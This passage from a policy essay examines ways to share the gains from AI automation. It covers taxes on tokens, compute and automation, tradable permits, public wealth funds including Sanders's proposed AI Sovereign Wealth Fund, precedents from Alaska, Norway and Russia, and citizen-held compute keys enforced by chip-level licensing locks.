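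The choice is therefore partly between faster growth and greater equality. Taxes on economic rents avoid some of this conflict, because they don't discourage investment. Korinek and Lockwood suggest taxing the rents from land, radio spectrum and satellite orbits, as well as monopoly profits. But a high profit may be a rent or the reward for a risky investment, and tax officials can't easily tell which.

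Some of the early money could come from workers who gain from AI. Jackson and Kanik propose taxing people who are needed to build it, such as machine learning engineers, to compensate those it replaces. They find that when a monopoly first introduces AI, its profits grow more slowly than displaced workers' losses, so a profits tax couldn't cover those losses alone, though it could later. The tax on engineers would first rise and then fall as the economy grew if the goal were to keep displaced workers' consumption at its old level, but it would have to keep rising to give every worker an equal share of the gains. Either plan works only while companies still need people to build AI.

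Consumption taxes would fail if the owners of AI stopped spending much of their income. Korinek and Lockwood consider a later stage in which AI systems, or a few people who already have everything they want, reinvest most of what the machines earn. The government would then have to tax AI capital directly. A higher tax would give people more now but leave less capital to tax in future. In the simplest version of their model, the best annual rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly estimated at about 4 per cent.

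This tax is heavier than it sounds, because it applies to the whole stock of capital. If the stock would otherwise grow by 20 per cent a year, a 4 per cent tax takes about a quarter of the growth. When Korinek and Lockwood assume that people are less willing to wait for a higher income, the best rate rises to 11 per cent. In both versions, they assume that the AI systems keep paying whatever the government demands. That is a big assumption for a time when citizens would have no labour to withhold.

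The two papers broadly agree on the order in which AI taxes would be useful. Korinek and Lockwood would use token taxes early, charging final customers but not businesses, and save taxes on compute and robots mainly for the later stage.

### Selling permits for compute and robots

In its Plan A scenario, AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends a different way to raise the money. Countries agree to limit their total production of compute and robots. They auction tradable permits, and the American government pays most of its proceeds to all adults as a Citizen's Dividend.

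Webull's *New Think Tank Forecast Sparks Jim Chanos' SpaceX Jab* reports that the dividend would start at $45,000 a person in 2032 and reach $1 million by 2035. In the scenario, only 8 per cent of Americans still have jobs by 2036–37, according to Rodriguez and Cox.

The United States has roughly 270 million adults, so the first dividend would cost about $12 trillion a year, well over a third of the country's present output. A dividend of $1 million each would cost about $270 trillion, more than twice the world's present output. This is affordable only because the plan assumes that the average person's real wealth will rise about 200-fold during the 2030s.

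Permits raise money by making machines scarce. If a robot costs $50,000 to build and its owner expects to earn $200,000 from it, companies will bid up to $150,000 for the right to build one. Without a limit on the number of robots, companies would keep building them until the extra profit disappeared, and the permits would be worth nothing.

Growiec and colleagues consider the plan equivalent to a capital tax combined with a basic income. They think it would be harder to evade than an ordinary capital tax, because companies would have to pay before they built anything. Inspectors would still need to find unlicensed chips and robots, and a country outside the agreement could attract companies by setting no limit.

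The dividend could also create pressure to weaken the limit. A government can sell a permanent permit only once, so its income would fall when it stopped issuing new ones, unless permits expired or carried an annual fee. Voters who lived on the dividend would then have a reason to demand more permits, even if the limit was meant to keep AI development safe.

### Taxing the decision to automate

*The AI Layoff Trap* argues for taxing automation because laid-off workers spend less, which reduces sales at many firms. A firm that automates keeps all of its savings but bears only a small part of the lost sales.

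Suppose seven firms each pay a wage of 60 for a task that AI can do for 30. Workers spend half their income on what these firms sell, and new jobs or benefits replace 30 per cent of the wages they lose. Each automated task then reduces the firms' combined sales by 0.5 × 0.7 × 60 = 21, a loss they share equally. The firm that automates saves 30 and loses 3 in sales, so it gains 27, but the seven firms together gain only 30 − 21 = 9.

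In the model, each additional task is harder to automate, so firms stop when the difficulty of the next one outweighs the gain. In this example, they would automate three times as many tasks as would maximise their combined profits, so even the owners would be better off with less automation. But each firm has a reason to automate whatever the others do. A tax of 18 on each automated task would charge a firm for the sales its rivals lose as a result and reduce its gain per task to 9.

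A basic income doesn't correct this in the model, because it adds the same amount to each firm's sales whether or not the firm automates. A tax on profits doesn't correct it either, because the choice that earns the most before tax still earns the most afterwards. Korinek and Lockwood, by contrast, conclude that capital taxes discourage investment. The results differ because firms in *The AI Layoff Trap* pay tax only on what remains after all their costs, whereas Korinek and Lockwood consider a tax on the return that investors require.

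The case for the tax depends on lost wages reducing firms' sales. In the basic model, owners spend nothing on the firms' products. In practice, they might spend some of their profits on those products, or invest in data centres and pay people to build them. The problem is smaller in an extension of the model where owners spend more. If displaced workers moved to better-paid jobs, the same reasoning would support a subsidy for automation. Governments can also support demand in other ways, as they do in recessions.

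An automation tax also helps workers by making the employer's alternative to their labour more expensive. In the wage example, a tax of 18 a day on a machine that costs 30 a day raises its cost to 48, the wage from 25 to 34, and the firm's loss on each strike day from 5 to 14. A tax on robots or compute could have a similar effect if employers paid it, but a tax on profits would not.

This protection lasts only while the machine and the tax together cost more than a person. If the machine became nearly free, a tax of 18 would be less than the worker's fallback of 20, so the firm would hire nobody. The government could keep raising the tax, but it would have to stop customers from buying the same goods from automated factories abroad.

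## Public wealth funds and individual shareholdings

A company can sometimes avoid a tax by moving abroad, but moving doesn't change who owns its shares. Trammell and Ho point out that if the public owned part of an AI company, the public would keep receiving dividends wherever the company went. The public can own shares in two ways. In a public wealth fund, the state holds the shares and uses the returns to pay for dividends or public services. Under universal basic capital, each person receives their own income-producing assets, such as company shares, usually with limits on selling them.

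| | Public wealth fund | Individual shareholdings |
|---|---|---|
| Who votes the shares | Officials who run the fund | Each holder, or the manager of an investment fund that holds the shares for them |
| If the company moves abroad | The fund keeps its shares and dividends | The holders keep theirs |
| How people could lose the asset | A government spends the fund or redirects its returns | Holders sell too cheaply, or a government seizes the accounts |

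Individual ownership gives people some protection from politicians, because courts usually defend private property more strongly than payments from the government budget. But in 2008 Argentina moved about $30 billion from workers' individual pension accounts into the state pension system.

Small investors often have no vote in practice either. The United States already has a very modest form of universal basic capital. A 2025 law gives each American child born from 2025 to 2028 an account with $1,000, invested in a fund of mostly American shares and locked until the child turns 18. At a return of 5 per cent a year above inflation, the $1,000 would grow to about $2,400 by then. The fund's manager, rather than the account holder, normally votes the shares.

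### The Sanders bill

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, proposed a far larger transfer in the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, introduced in the U.S. Senate on 18 June 2026. The bill covers companies that take in more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, AI chips and related equipment, large AI models or advanced robotics. A company with other businesses would have 90 days to separate them from its AI business.

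Each AI company would then issue new shares to a public fund until the fund owned half of it. A company with 100 shares would issue another 100, and its existing shareholders would go from owning all of it to owning half. The fund would get half of every class of share, so founders whose shares carry extra votes couldn't outvote it.

The $7 trillion figure in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, is based on current share values. Divided among 340 million people, it is about $20,600 each. The bill would pay out 5 per cent a year, less running costs, which is about $1,030 per person before those costs are deducted. A 4 per cent payout would be about $820.

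It isn't clear where this money would come from. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reports that the fund could not sell its shares and would rely on company dividends, although Sanders acknowledged that many AI firms are not yet profitable. A 5 per cent payout would cost $350 billion a year. Private shareholders would own the other half and receive the same dividends, so the companies would have to pay out $700 billion in total. Large technology companies typically pay dividends of less than 1 per cent of their market value. At 0.5 per cent, the fund would collect $35 billion, or about $100 a person.

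The payment wouldn't be automatic, either. The bill authorises Congress to spend the money each year and lets it choose between cash payments and services such as health care, education and housing. A later Congress could therefore stop the cash payments without repealing the law.

A seven-member commission would vote the fund's shares and choose its representatives on company boards. The commission would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, and its representatives could put these goals ahead of a company's profits. With half the votes, the commission could block a proposal but could not pass one if all the other shareholders opposed it. The bill forbids the commission to coordinate the behaviour of competing companies. This rule protects competition, but it could stop the commission from asking all AI companies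 to replace workers more slowly, even though a slowdown would cost each company least if they all took part.

The president would appoint the commissioners, with the Senate's consent, from lists drawn up by the Speaker of the House and the Senate majority leader. No more than four could belong to one party, and the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. That protection may be weak, because in 2025 the Supreme Court let President Trump dismiss members of several agencies with similar protection while their lawsuits continued.

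Policy analysts quoted by The Center Square expect the bill to drive AI companies abroad. To prevent this, the bill would treat a company that moves as American if its old shareholders still own more than half of it, or if its managers stay in the United States and it does significant business there. A company that moved after the fund received its shares would still have the fund as a shareholder. New companies are harder to keep, because founders who expect to pass the $200 million threshold could start them abroad.

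The effect on new investment may be a bigger problem. Sanders describes the levy as a one-time tax, but whenever a company issued more shares, it would have to give the fund an equal number. Suppose a company is worth 1,000 and the fund owns half. The company raises 100 from a new investor and is now worth 1,100. The fund's half is worth 550 and the investor's shares are worth 100, which leaves 450 for the earlier private shareholders, down from 500. They break even only if the investment raises the company's value by 200. Companies could avoid this by borrowing or reinvesting their profits, but a young company without profits has to raise most of its money by selling shares.

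Congress could remove this rule and let new investment dilute the fund gradually. The fund would then lose its half of the votes, so keeping control conflicts directly with attracting capital.

The bill would also face a constitutional challenge if it passed, because the Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes. Calling the transfer a tax may not exempt it from this requirement. The Hoover Institution says it is uncertain whether such a transfer is legally and politically feasible, and contrasts the transfer with Canada's public pension fund, which invests contributions from workers and employers.

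The U.S. Senate lists the bill as S. 4825. Roll Call judged in June that it was unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress. If both houses do not pass it before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and Sanders would have to introduce it again.

The idea is popular, although Congress seems unlikely to enact it. In a July survey of 1,690 American adults by the polling firm Verasight, 69 per cent supported forcing AI companies to transfer 50 per cent of their stock to a public wealth fund (Stanciuc, 2026, *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms*). The article warns that question wording can affect the answers. Support might also fall during a long campaign against the bill, like the one Swedish business owners fought against the wage-earner funds.

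### OpenAI's proposal and the Trump administration

OpenAI suggested a public wealth fund in April 2026, two months before Sanders introduced the bill. Gardels quotes the passage on the fund in full in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*. The fund would invest in a wide range of long-term assets, including AI companies and businesses that use AI, and could pay its returns directly to citizens. OpenAI left policymakers and AI companies to decide where the initial money would come from. *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (OpenAI, 2026) calls the company's ideas "early and exploratory". By June, OpenAI had received more than 400 responses and was choosing researchers to fund.

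Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had earlier proposed that companies above a certain size give a public wealth fund shares worth 2.5 per cent of their market value every year. If the fund kept all the shares, it would own about 22 per cent of each company after 10 years and half after about 27. This is slow enough that opponents would have many elections in which to stop the plan, as with Sweden's original plan.

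In July the Financial Times reported a smaller offer from Altman, who proposed that leading AI companies each give 5 per cent of their shares (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government…*). Even if every company in Sanders's $7 trillion estimate did so, the fund would hold $700 billion, or about $2,060 a person. At a 4 per cent payout, each person would receive about $82 a year.

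OpenAI proposed donating 5% of its shares to a US sovereign wealth fund, partly to secure good relations with the administration. The talks were preliminary, and any formal step would probably need approval from Congress, according to Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI запропонувала пожертвувати 5% своїх акцій суверенному фонду добробуту США*.

When reporters asked about public stakes in June, President Trump said that making Americans partners in AI "would be a beautiful thing" and that dividend payments were under consideration (NOTUS, *Trump Is Talking With Tech Executives About Acquiring 'Pieces' of Major AI Companies*). There was still no firm plan by the autumn. In an interview published on 1 October, Trump ruled out nationalising the leading AI companies but said "I might" about taking shares in them. Stan (2026), in *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*, adds that Anthropic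 and the administration have denied discussing a stake in Anthropic.

The administration has taken stakes in chipmakers, mining companies and quantum computing firms, often in exchange for federal money that originally came without such a condition, according to Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026). In the best-known case, the government agreed in August 2025 to buy 433.3 million Intel shares at $20.47 each, a 9.9 per cent stake (Quartz, 2026). Eight months later, the holding had risen from about $9 billion to more than $50 billion, according to Malay Mail (2026).

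That is a very good return, but Americans have no individual claim on the gain, which comes to about $120 a person. Trump has talked of selling the shares slowly, and nothing in the arrangement resembles a permanent fund.

### Alaska and Norway

Alaska has the longest-running public wealth fund that pays a cash dividend. In 1976 its voters amended the state constitution to put at least a quarter of the state's royalties from oil and other minerals into the Alaska Permanent Fund. The legislature can't spend the principal without another amendment, but it controls the earnings. The first dividend, in 1982, was $1,000 for each resident, including children.

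For more than 30 years Alaska's dividend seemed politically impossible to cut. In a 1999 advisory vote, 83 per cent of voters opposed using the fund's earnings to pay for government. But oil prices fell sharply in 2014, and the state had no statewide income or sales tax to fall back on. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money for the dividend, cutting it from roughly $2,050 to $1,022. The state's supreme court ruled the next year that the dividend is ordinary spending, which politicians must approve annually.

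The dividend has varied widely since then. It was $3,284 in 2022, $1,312 in 2023, $1,702 in 2024 and $1,000 in 2025, according to Sanders's bill. After inflation, the 2025 payment was worth less than a third of the first dividend. The fund has kept growing and holds more than $89 billion, according to a summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*.

Alaska's constitution therefore protected the capital much better than voters protected their dividend. The Sanders bill risks the same outcome, because it also leaves each year's payment to politicians. Pressure to cut the dividend could be greater after automation, when a government that had lost most of its revenue from wage taxes would still need money for schools and hospitals.

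Norway's fund is far larger, at $2.1 trillion according to The Fulcrum. It helps finance public services and has never paid individual dividends. Since 2001, governments of both left and right have broadly followed a rule of spending only the fund's expected return after inflation, which they now put at 3 per cent a year. They have sometimes spent more in a crisis, but none has emptied the fund.

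Norway also invests the fund only abroad, which spreads the risk and keeps politicians from using it to support favoured local companies. A fund that held only American AI companies would lack both protections. But Norway's fund, like its democracy in general, has succeeded in a country that still needs its workers.

### Russia's vouchers and Alaska Native corporations

Politicians can't cut the dividends people receive on their own shares, but people can sell those shares. Russia tried individual shareholding from October 1992, when its government began issuing privatisation vouchers to almost every citizen, about 148 million people, for a small fee. Each voucher had a face value of 10,000 roubles, around $40 at the time. People could exchange their vouchers for shares in state companies at auctions, put them in an investment fund or sell them for cash.

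Many Russians sold their vouchers quickly. Inflation had wiped out their savings, and few could judge what a share in a Soviet factory was worth. At times a voucher sold for less than $10. Several hundred investment funds collected around a third of the vouchers, and many later failed or disappeared with people's money. By mid-1994 the prices at voucher auctions implied that all of Russian industry was worth less than $12 billion, or about $80 a citizen.

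A ban on selling would have kept more Russians as shareholders, but it might not have made them much better off. Managers and employees had special rights to buy shares in their own companies and ended up with about two-thirds of the typical privatised firm, which usually left the managers in charge. Some managers moved profits into companies they owned or issued new shares that made other shareholders' stakes nearly worthless. A small group of businessmen got the most valuable oil and metals companies in a separate scheme in 1995 and 1996. Russia's experience is good evidence that poor people will sell assets cheaply in a crisis, but the concentration of wealth that followed also had other causes.

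Alaska Native corporations are a test of the opposite rule, a ban on selling shares. In 1971 Congress settled Native land claims in Alaska by transferring about 44 million acres and $962.5 million to new corporations owned by Native people. Around 80,000 people enrolled, and each typically received 100 shares in a regional corporation. The law banned sales for 20 years. As the deadline approached, many feared that outsiders would buy the companies and their land, so Congress kept the ban in place unless a corporation's shareholders vote to end it. Shareholders can still leave shares to their heirs or give them to close relatives.

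More than 50 years later, the rule against selling shares has kept the corporations in Native ownership, as Congress intended, and several are among the largest businesses in Alaska. But the economist Steve Colt found in 2001 that the 12 regional corporations in Alaska had lost about 80 per cent of their original cash in their own business operations by 1993. Shareholders could vote against the directors, but they couldn't sell their shares and put the money somewhere safer. Dividends have also differed greatly, depending partly on how much oil, timber or minerals each region has.

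The original law also gave no shares to anyone born after 18 December 1971. Some corporations have since voted to issue shares to younger people, while others have left younger people to inherit shares. Existing shareholders have a financial reason to refuse new shares, because each one reduces their dividend. A public fund avoids this problem if it pays every resident, including each new child, as Alaska's does.

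These cases suggest that universal basic capital should consist of a broad mix of assets that people can't cash out or borrow against, with a new allocation for each generation. People might still be allowed to switch between approved funds to escape bad managers. These restrictions would limit people's freedom and leave some who need money urgently worse off. Giving people a second, smaller holding that they could sell would reduce the hardship.

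### A government with shares to protect

Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, raises the possibility that a government would find it hard to regulate companies it partly owned. If a safety rule reduced the value of AI companies by 10 per cent, the Sanders fund would lose $700 billion, or about $2,060 a person. Voters who lived on its dividends might also oppose the rule.

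Some evidence supports this worry. The political scientists David Konisky and Manuel Teodoro found in 2016 that publicly owned power plants, hospitals and water utilities in the United States broke environmental laws more often than private ones and were less likely to be penalised. Governments owned those organisations outright, so the finding is weaker evidence about a fund with a minority stake. In November 2025, Norway's parliament suspended the ethical rules under which the country's wealth fund excludes companies, after ministers warned that the rules might force the fund to sell its shares in some of the world's largest technology firms.

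The government already has an interest in AI profits because it taxes them, at a federal rate of 21 per cent. If a public fund also owned half of the AI companies, as Sanders proposes, the public would receive about 60 per cent of any extra profit. With the 5 per cent stake Altman proposes, it would receive about 25 per cent, only slightly more than it does now. The conflict of interest is therefore serious under Sanders's plan and slight under Altman's. The bill tries to limit it by giving the shares to a separate commission with a duty to promote public safety, but Congress and the president would still write the rules for AI and benefit from the dividends.

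AI companies may welcome a public stake for the same reason. Zuckerman suggests they may want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own struggle to make a profit. A company that expects new rules to cut its value by 10 per cent would gain by giving away 5 per cent of its shares to prevent them. Sanders's bill bans using the fund for bailouts, but it doesn't stop Congress from rescuing a company with other money. The easiest defence is for the government to accept the shares without promising anything in return, although a company is unlikely to offer them on those terms.

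Others would rather influence AI through regulation or publicly built models. Blueprint for Free Speech's *How public good can trump private profit* describes the view of Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier, two technology academics, that governments should regulate AI as they regulate airlines and drug companies. Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) also favours AI built by public institutions, such as the Swiss model Apertus. With a good public model, people could refuse a bad offer from an AI company and use the public version instead. But Apertus is well behind the leading models, and keeping up with them would take a lot of compute.

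Share prices could also fall. A fund that owned half the shares would bear half the loss in their value, although Sanders's office says the companies would bear the losses, not the federal government. The government would have paid nothing for the shares, so it couldn't end up poorer than it started, but people who had come to depend on the dividend could lose income. If AI shares lost half their value, a 4 per cent payout would drop from $820 a person to $410.

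One reply is that AI shares would act as insurance for workers. If AI replaces many people, the shares should do well when wages do badly. If AI disappoints, the shares will fall but more people will keep their jobs. The insurance would fail if AI replaced workers while competition kept AI companies' profits low, as in Goldstein and Salib's scenario for 2045. The Sanders fund would also own data centres and chip companies, but not land or power stations. OpenAI's more diversified fund would insure workers better against this scenario, if it were large enough to pay a useful income.

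### People outside the United States

Sanders's bill justifies public ownership on the grounds that AI derives its value from "humanity's collective intelligence", yet it would pay only Americans, who make up about 4 per cent of humanity. If the same $7 trillion were shared equally among everyone, each person would get about $850, or $34 a year at a 4 per cent payout. That would be a useful sum in the poorest countries, but American politicians have little reason to propose such a split.

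The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggests a different approach in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025). Private companies would develop advanced AI under their home government's rules, and people and governments around the world could buy shares in them. Bostrom argues that this would be easier to set up than alternatives such as a secret national project or an international laboratory, because it builds on existing company and property law. It would also give other countries a stake in a project that they might otherwise try to obstruct.

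Norway's public wealth fund already owns shares in the big American technology companies, so Norwegians will receive part of the income from AI even if Norway develops none. A country without savings can't do this, nor can a person with no money to invest. Open investment would spread AI profits across borders, but mostly to people who are already wealthy. Aid agencies or development banks could buy shares for poorer countries, but they would have to start before the shares became much more expensive.

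Foreign shareholders would also depend on the country where the company is based. They can't vote in its elections, and its government could raise taxes on their dividends or freeze their assets, as Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves in 2022. Widespread foreign ownership might make a government more reluctant to do either, because other investors would be frightened off. The government would have less reason to hold back if the country's AI companies no longer needed outside capital.

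### Do shareholders have leverage?

A citizen with an equal share of the Sanders fund would have an indirect claim on about one vote in 680 million. Even a large investor may have little influence. In November 2025, Norway's fund, which owned just over 1 per cent of Tesla, voted against a pay award for Elon Musk worth up to $1 trillion. The award passed with more than 75 per cent of the votes.

Selling shares isn't much of a threat either, because someone else buys them and the company carries on as before. Investors can put pressure on a company by refusing to provide new money, but this doesn't work if the company can pay for its own expansion.

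The government's stake in Intel is passive almost by design. Fortune (2025) reports that the government took no board seat or role in running the company and agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. Before the deal, it had bargaining power mostly because it could withhold grants that Intel wanted. It used some of that power to obtain shares that give it little say in the company.

If the commission held half the votes in every large AI company, it could reject directors, mergers and other major decisions, so companies would have to negotiate with it. But this leverage would belong to seven officials, whom citizens could influence only by voting for the politicians who appoint them. That would work only if elections still constrain a government that doesn't need people's work. A large income from AI shares could also make the government less dependent on its citizens, as oil income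 has done for some dictators. Individual shareholdings avoid that danger only if millions of small holders can organise their votes.

Legal control of a company may also be weaker than it looks. OpenAI's board had full authority over the company when it dismissed Altman in November 2023, but more than 700 of the roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. The employees had this power because OpenAI could not do without their labour. They would lose it after full automation, so shareholders' votes might count for more, provided that the courts could still enforce those votes against the people running the machines.

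Even small shareholdings can give ordinary people collective leverage when the company owns something that others need. One proposed transport route for Pebble, a large copper and gold mine planned in south-west Alaska, crossed land belonging to the Pedro Bay Corporation, a Native village corporation with fewer than 200 shareholders. In 2021 the shareholders voted by a large majority to let a conservation group buy the right to keep more than 44,000 acres undeveloped, which blocked that route.

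## Giving each citizen control of a share of compute

A compute entitlement is a citizen's right to use, lease or withhold a set share of compute. Like the Pedro Bay shareholders, citizens would control something that others need.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues first suggest sharing the gains from automation through a value-added tax on AI services, with rebates. They warn that this may not last, because a later government could withhold the money. They propose a more durable arrangement in which states give each person a unique key to a portion of compute that only that person could activate or lease to others. Citizens who disliked the terms could leave their portion idle, much as workers can withhold their labour.

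The proposal is one paragraph long and doesn't specify how large each share would be, who would pay for the chips or how the keys would work. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* put the world total in January 2026 at the equivalent of more than 15 million H100s, an Nvidia chip from 2022. If American adults held keys to a fifth of that, about 90 people would share each chip. If each chip rented for $2 an hour, each person's share would earn about $195 a year. The shares could become more valuable as the total grows, but the income is so small for now that the case for keys depends on the bargaining power they would give people.

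### Access without the power to stop anything

Sam Altman raised a similar-sounding idea on a podcast in May 2024, when he wondered whether the future might look "more like Universal Basic Compute than Universal Basic Income", as Slashdot's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Wants AI in the Hands of the People* quotes him. Everybody would get a share of the compute of a future model, GPT-7, and could use that share, resell it or donate it to cancer research. According to TechSpot, he never gave further details.

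Altman has returned to the idea several times. In his February 2025 essay, *Three Observations*, he warned that the balance of power between capital and labour "could easily get messed up" and raised the idea of a "compute budget" for everyone on Earth. That July, according to Harvey (2025) in *Sam Altman's Most Honest AI Interview Ever Is Wild*, he suggested dividing part of the world's AI capacity equally among all people, who could use, sell or pool their shares. By 2026 he was talking more loosely about collective ownership "in compute or in equities or something else", as quoted by Weeks in *Sam Altman and Elon Musk want to design your safety net*. In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) promise everyone a "personal AGI", meaning their own highly capable AI system.

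None of these versions includes a lock that would let citizens stop the chips from running. If someone left their slice of GPT-7 unused, the company would still control the chips and could use them for another customer. The July 2025 version comes closest to a compute key, since a large group of people could refuse to sell their shares. But that would cause a shortage only if data centres had to leave the unsold capacity idle.

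Public computing centres also give people access to compute without the power to withhold it from others. California's legislature passed a bill in 2024 that included CalCompute, a public cluster for startups, researchers and community groups. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it after OpenAI lobbied him to, Tech Policy Press reports. A narrower law in 2025 revived the plan for the cluster. A researcher who could use CalCompute would have a better fallback if a cloud company's prices were too high, whereas a compute key would worsen the fallback of anyone who needed the keyholder's compute.

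Trammell and Ho use an extreme example to show how far citizens' tangible control could go. In it, each person owns some valuable equipment or buildings, fitted with a device that lets the owner direct them, shut them down or even destroy them. Trammell and Ho admit that this might sound cartoonish, and that putting destruction mechanisms in critical infrastructure could be immensely risky.

A switch that pauses a chip would be more useful in most disputes than one that destroys it. A citizen can reactivate a paused chip after a deal, just as strikers can return to work, but someone who destroys a chip loses all its future earnings, so the other side would have reason to doubt the threat. Destruction makes more sense as a deterrent to seizure. ASML can reportedly disable its chipmaking machines in Taiwan remotely, which gives China less to gain from an invasion.

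### How a chip could require permission to run

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, describes a lock that could support a system of keys, although Petrie designed it to prevent the unauthorised use of chips, including stolen ones. Each chip would contain thousands of small circuits called security blocks. Each block would control a simple operation that the chip can't do without, such as addition or the routing of data. The lock would work as follows:

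1. When the chip powers on, each block has a usage allowance of zero, so the operation it controls doesn't work.
2. The block generates a long random number and sends it to an authoriser, probably through the chip's owner.
3. The authoriser signs the number with a secret cryptographic key. The result is a licence that works only for that number.
4. The block checks the signature with a public key built into its circuits. A public key can verify a signature but can't produce one.
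5. If the signature is genuine, the block adds a set amount to its allowance. Each operation uses up one unit, and at zero the block stops until it receives another licence.

A chip would stop unless somebody kept approving it. Petrie prefers this to a remote "off" signal because whoever held a chip could disconnect it and shield it from signals. The random numbers prevent anyone from reusing an old licence, and the main design stores no secret on the chip that a thief could extract. Petrie estimates that 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5 per cent of the area of an H100. An attacker would have to disable most of them without damaging the circuits around them.

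A flaw in the lock's blocks could stop a chip that had permission to run. Petrie expects the lock's hardware to take years to design and manufacture, and new chips would take even longer to replace the old ones. An earlier proposal by Petrie, which uses firmware and the security hardware already in chips, would be quicker to introduce but easier to break.

### What a citizen scheme would still need

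Petrie leaves open who should issue licences, but mentions national regulators and countries in an international agreement as possibilities. Giving that power to millions of citizens would be much harder.

A chip could not easily check every citizen's signature. The public keys of 270 million American adults would take more than eight gigabytes, and each of the thousands of blocks would need its own copy. Petrie also builds the public keys into the circuit, because keys added after manufacturing might be easier to tamper with. This means the list couldn't change when people died or came of age.

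In a more practical scheme, a few authorisers would issue licences only on citizens' instructions. They could set the usage allowance in proportion to the shares that citizens agreed to release. If 90 people shared a chip equally and 27 withheld their portions, the authorisers could license 70 per cent of a normal day's operations.

Few people would want to negotiate over their 16 minutes of chip time a day, so they would need somebody to pool and lease their shares. A commercial leasing company would be convenient but would rarely have a reason to withhold compute. A co-operative could let its members vote on when to withhold it. One small precedent is the Inference Cooperative's *Compute Working Group*, in which members of an AI co-operative study what the other members want from its computing infrastructure and bring them proposals for changing it. But choosing a supplier is far easier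 than organising a strike by millions of people.

People would also lose their keys. By one estimate, about a fifth of all bitcoin is in wallets that its owners can no longer open. If the lock stopped chips by default, lost or forgotten keys would leave a lot of compute idle. Citizens could avoid this by giving a standing instruction to lease their portion. If they cancelled it, the change would take effect only when the current licence ran out. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, so that chips can keep running through a network failure, but longer licences would also delay a strike.

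Somebody would have to verify people's identities and replace their keys. Estonia already does this for nearly all its residents, who have identity cards containing cryptographic keys. In 2017 its government suspended the certificates on about 760,000 cards after researchers found a security flaw. That was a sensible precaution, but it shows that a state issuing everyone's keys may be able to disable them all at once.

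A government that obtained the authorisers' secret keys could also run the chips without asking anyone. Petrie's defence against key theft is a quorum, in which several independent parties must cooperate to issue a licence. Suppose a chip needs approval from 71 of 100 co-operatives. Any 30 of them could stop it, and a government that controlled 70 still couldn't run it. If only 51 had to approve, stopping the chip would take 50. Such a quorum would stop the whole chip, so it wouldn't follow each citizen's instructions in proportion to their share.

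The quorum would be useless if the chip secretly accepted another key. Petrie recommends auditing the final design and taking apart a sample of finished chips to look for unauthorised changes. In a citizen scheme, the inspectors would have to be independent of the government as well as the manufacturer.

Finally, whoever holds a chip's key can stop it, but running it also takes a building, power and cooling. The data centre's owner could charge so much for these that the citizens earned almost nothing. The law would have to guarantee hosting on reasonable terms, or the co-operatives would need data centres of their own.

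### A compute strike

Suppose citizens hold 20 per cent of all compute and 30 per cent of them withhold their portions. The supply falls by 0.2 × 0.3, or 6 per cent. If total compute doubles every year, the time it takes for growth to replace the missing 6 per cent is:

365 × log₂(1 / 0.94) ≈ 33 days

Compute has been growing faster than that. Emberson reports in *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds* that it has grown 3.3 times a year since 2022. At that rate, the replacement would take about 19 days. Growth may have slowed since. According to more recent data from the research group Epoch AI, the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from roughly six times in 2023. If total capacity also grew 2.5 times a year, the replacement would take 25 days.

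After the 33 days, users would still have less compute than they would have had without the strike. If citizens keep control of a fifth of a growing total, the economy stays about 33 days behind for as long as the strike lasts. If they hold keys to a fixed number of chips, their share falls from 20 to 10 per cent in a year. The same strike then removes only 3 per cent of compute and sets the economy back 16 days.

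A bigger strike would be much harder to wait out:

| Citizens' share of compute | Citizens who withhold | Fall in supply | Time to replace it if compute doubles yearly | If it grows 3.3 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30% | 6% | 33 days | 19 days |
| 50% | 30% | 15% | 86 days | 50 days |
| 20% | 80% | 16% | 92 days | 53 days |
| 50% | 80% | 40% | 269 days | 156 days |

Even a small shortage can do a lot of damage if people can't adjust. In late 1973, Arab oil producers cut output by about 7 per cent of the world's supply, and the price of oil roughly quadrupled within a few months, although exporting governments also raised their official prices directly. Other producers couldn't replace the lost oil quickly, and drivers and factories needed time to reduce their use. Many users of AI could adapt more easily by postponing less urgent jobs or switching to smaller models.

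A compute strike also differs from a labour strike in who bears the cost. If a 1 per cent rise in the price of compute reduces demand by about 0.5 per cent, a 6 per cent fall in supply raises the price by about 13 per cent. The owners of the other 80 per cent of compute gain from the strike, because they earn 13 per cent more on whatever they rent out. The strike mainly hurts those who have to rent compute, which could include AI developers and government agencies.

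Strikers might do more harm by targeting one user. Large training runs connect thousands of chips, and a fault in one can interrupt the whole job. Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, but the job still ran productively more than 90 per cent of the time. A company that expected a strike could also use citizen-controlled chips only for work that is easy to pause.

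### When withholding would hurt

Citizens would need control of a large share of compute, and somebody would have to pay every year for their holdings to grow with the total. Epoch AI puts investment in AI at close to $1 trillion a year. A fifth of that is about $200 billion, or $740 for each American adult. A rich country could afford this, but it is nearly four times the annual rent in the earlier example, partly because today's investment is paying for a much larger stock of chips than existed in January.

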